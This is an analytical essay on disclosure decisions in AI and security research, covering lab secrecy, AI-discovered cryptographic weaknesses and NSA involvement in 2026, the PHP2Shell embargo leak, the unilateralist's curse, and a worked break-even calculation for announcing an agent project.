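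Wasil and colleagues recommend that developers fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing, and set up review boards that include safety and security staff. They also suggest storing findings in private repositories with time stamps. Researchers usually want credit for their discoveries, and the time stamps would let them prove later that they were first, which removes one reason to publish early.

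### Would strict secrecy be safer?

Some people in AI safety have wanted to withhold much more. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began keeping its new research internal by default, publishing results only if someone made a specific case for releasing them, usually that doing so would help safety. Two years later the institute reported that this research had made limited progress. Outsiders can't tell whether secrecy was partly responsible, because they never saw the work. Others have since called on everyone with insights about AI, including safety researchers, to stop publishing them.

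One reply to that call compares the sizes of the two fields. Suppose ten times as many people work on making AI more capable as on making it safer, and both groups are equally good. Even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities progress would speed up by only about 10%. Their published safety work presumably helps capabilities much less than that. But if they stopped publishing and this slowed safety research by half, capabilities progress would be delayed only very slightly in return.

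That reply's weak point is its assumption that safety research advances capabilities at most in proportion to its share of researchers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback started as a safety technique and helped turn language models into products that people wanted to buy. A few cases like that could outweigh hundreds of harmless papers, though people still disagree about how much sooner the technique brought commercial chatbots. The reply also doesn't justify launch announcements, because the people building Anthropic's best agents mostly work on capabilities. It supports publishing a study of deceptive agents but not a guide to coordinating agents.

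*On closed-door AI safety research* describes the drawbacks of companies keeping their safety research secret. Each company needs its own team to solve the same problem, and outside researchers have to guess which problems the companies have already solved. A developer may also release a model that a competitor's unpublished technique would have made safer. However, the post says companies should withhold some safety work, including methods that bypass released models' safeguards and early results that might cause a false alarm.

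A company can also call a merely embarrassing finding dangerous. Leo Gao of OpenAI said in an online discussion that the company publishes most of its research on existential risk, but Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks. Another former employee said it was much harder to publish work on a policy problem without also offering a solution. A strict secrecy policy would make such resistance easier to justify, which is a reason to have someone outside the company review what it withholds.

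### Weaknesses in encryption

AI developers faced several of these choices at once in 2026, when their models became good at finding weaknesses in cryptography. The first findings were fairly easy to handle because they affected no system in use, so Anthropic could publish them without helping attackers. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better. The internet is replacing its older public-key algorithms with post-quantum ones, designed to withstand quantum computers, and a weak candidate is easier to drop before everyone has adopted it.

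While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Both told the US government, and the findings stayed secret for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private discussions began in the summer and also involved Google, to a lesser extent.

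A private warning suits this kind of danger well because organizations can take years to replace encryption throughout their systems, and publishing the method would give attackers a head start. But the government may respond in ways the public can't see. On 3 December, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also wanted them to limit any later work to a small team coordinating with it. VandeHei reported a similar request from the Trump administration and said it was unclear whether all the companies had agreed. The NSA then disputed these reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. Outsiders therefore can't be sure what the agency asked for or judge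 whether the request was wise.

Officials and companies handled the public part badly. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum encryption, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. Two days later the NSA urged everyone to move to post-quantum encryption faster, citing private disclosures that it did not describe. The published attack was unrelated to the private findings, but many people had no way of knowing that. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the dire speculation that followed, including rumours that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and that a US official felt the need to say that people "don't need to hoard food".

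On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat, did not affect the US post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. A rival could use the dates to estimate how advanced the companies' unreleased models were. The companies didn't announce a pause, but they promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards may also hinder some honest cryptographers.

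The statement seems to have withheld the right things, but it came three days late. If the companies and the NSA had published the same few facts with the warning on 2 December, they could have prevented some of the panic without telling attackers anything more. A vague warning about encryption is probably worse than no warning or a short, specific one, because people can't tell what to protect or how soon.

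Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, wanted companies to be careful about disclosure without slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust cryptography because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two American companies found weaknesses separately within months, which supports her point that others could do the same. The piece discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

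The best reason for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. If stealing a method is much easier than discovering it, research creates a danger even if the company never publishes it. Goldwasser's argument is stronger the closer foreign laboratories are to finding the same weaknesses. A pause would be a decision about what to build, so a company could accept her view on research and still say almost nothing in public.

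### The PHP leak

Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, stayed secret only until the day before the fixes. Under the right conditions, an attacker could use them to run code on somebody else's server. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer had noticed signs of one problem in 2024, but the security team couldn't agree on a repair and nobody then knew how to exploit it. On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Calif independently reported the same underlying fault. The foundation made the repair its top priority and planned to release it on 22 October.

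News of the flaws spread on 20 October, 70 days after those reports. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) says that people online shared the wrong release time and exaggerated the severity score. Calif then accidentally published a video of a working attack and deleted it, but copies spread. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day, but couldn't release it sooner because distributors were still preparing the fix for their users. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) says that the rumours were right about how serious the danger was, but that the most widely repeated advice applied to only one of the two flaws. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

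*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) recounts that on 16 October, four days before the leak, a researcher told Chainguard, a software security company, only that something was coming in PHP. That night, according to its chief executive, Chainguard found the flaw using its own tools and a basic prompt to a leading AI model. For AI developers, this is the most worrying part of the episode. Chainguard got the full details the next day, and later released its own fixed versions more than six hours before everyone else.

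Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said other security companies had confirmed real attacks by then. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, said they had seen only people probing. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. Both men could be describing the same failed attempts, which would weaken Lorenc's case for acting alone but would not make it unreasonable.

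Nearly 100 vendors had agreed to wait, and one broke the agreement. Bostrom and two colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If many people can each reveal a secret, the one who most overestimates the benefit decides for everyone. As a made-up example, suppose each holder independently has a 1% chance of revealing it early. The chance that somebody does is about 5% with five holders and 63% with 100. The PHP team had to tell many vendors because the vendors had to distribute the fix. The companies that found the encryption weaknesses could share the details with far fewer people, which may be why their secret lasted longer.

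Chainguard's discovery also suggests that publishing a result but withholding the method will offer less protection as AI improves. The company learned where to look from a few words, and its AI model did the remaining work overnight. Withholding the method probably protects advances in agents better for now, because testing a new way to organize a thousand agents may take days and a great deal of computing power, while a program can quickly test whether an attack works. But rivals can use their own agents to run those tests, so this difference may shrink.

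### A break-even calculation for one announcement

Suppose a developer has finished a project with a thousand agents, has not released the system, and is deciding whether to announce the result. The numbers below are invented. If rivals learn of the result now, they gain 10 days, and each day does 1 point of harm. If governments and safety researchers learn of it now, their earlier preparation is worth 6 points. Without an announcement, there is a 50% chance that rivals hear anyway and a 10% chance that governments and researchers do. Rivals are more likely to hear because rumours travel faster within the industry.

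The net value of announcing is *B*(1 − *g*) − *dc*(1 − *r*), where *B* is the value of preparation, *g* is the chance that governments and researchers hear anyway, *d* is the days gained, *c* is the harm per day and *r* is the chance that rivals hear anyway. With these numbers, the benefit is 6 × 0.9, or 5.4 points, and the harm is 10 × 1 × 0.5, or 5 points. Announcing is better by 0.4 points, which is practically a tie. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which changes both chances of a leak.

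| Assumption | Harm | Benefit | Net value of announcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.0 | 5.4 | +0.4 |
| Rivals gain 2 days | 1.0 | 5.4 | +4.4 |
| Rivals gain 30 days | 15.0 | 5.4 | −9.6 |
| Each day does 2 points of harm | 10.0 | 5.4 | −4.6 |
| Preparation is worth only 2 points | 5.0 | 1.8 | −3.2 |
| Rivals have a 90% chance of hearing anyway | 1.0 | 5.4 | +4.4 |
| Everyone has a 50% chance of hearing anyway | 5.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
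| Everyone has a 90% chance of hearing anyway | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The last two rows show why it isn't enough to defend an announcement by saying the news would have leaked anyway, as people often do. If a leak would reach everyone equally, it removes the same share of the announcement's harm and benefit, which makes the decision less important but can't reverse it. A likely leak favours announcing only if rivals would hear the news and the people who need to prepare wouldn't, or would hear a garbled version, as many website owners did with PHP.

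The number of days that rivals gain matters most here because it is so uncertain. The break-even point is 10.8 days, and reasonable guesses run from zero to well over a month. The value of preparation matters second most, since it falls to zero if officials read the announcement and don't act. Christiano's guess that the benefits of sharing are at least five times the harms would put the benefit at 25 points or more, enough for sharing to remain worthwhile under every change in the table. But he was thinking of careful evaluations, and a launch film would presumably do less to help people prepare.

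The same calculation can compare ways of disclosing the result. Suppose that leaving the method out of a public announcement cuts the rivals' gain from 10 days to 4. The harm falls to 2 points, and the announcement has a net value of 3.4. A private briefing for officials might provide half the preparation, worth 2.7 points after allowing for leaks, while raising the chance that rivals hear from 50% to 60%, which adds 1 point of harm. Its net value is 1.7, so the announcement is better. But if a hint is almost as useful to rivals as the full account and still gives them 8 days, the announcement's net value is only 1.4 and the private briefing is better. The two are equal when the hint gives rivals 7.4 days.

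A developer could estimate that last number before publishing. It could give the draft announcement to engineers who hadn't worked on the project, or to agents without access to the project's files, and measure how much faster they reproduced the result than a similar group that hadn't read the draft. Chainguard accidentally ran half of this experiment.
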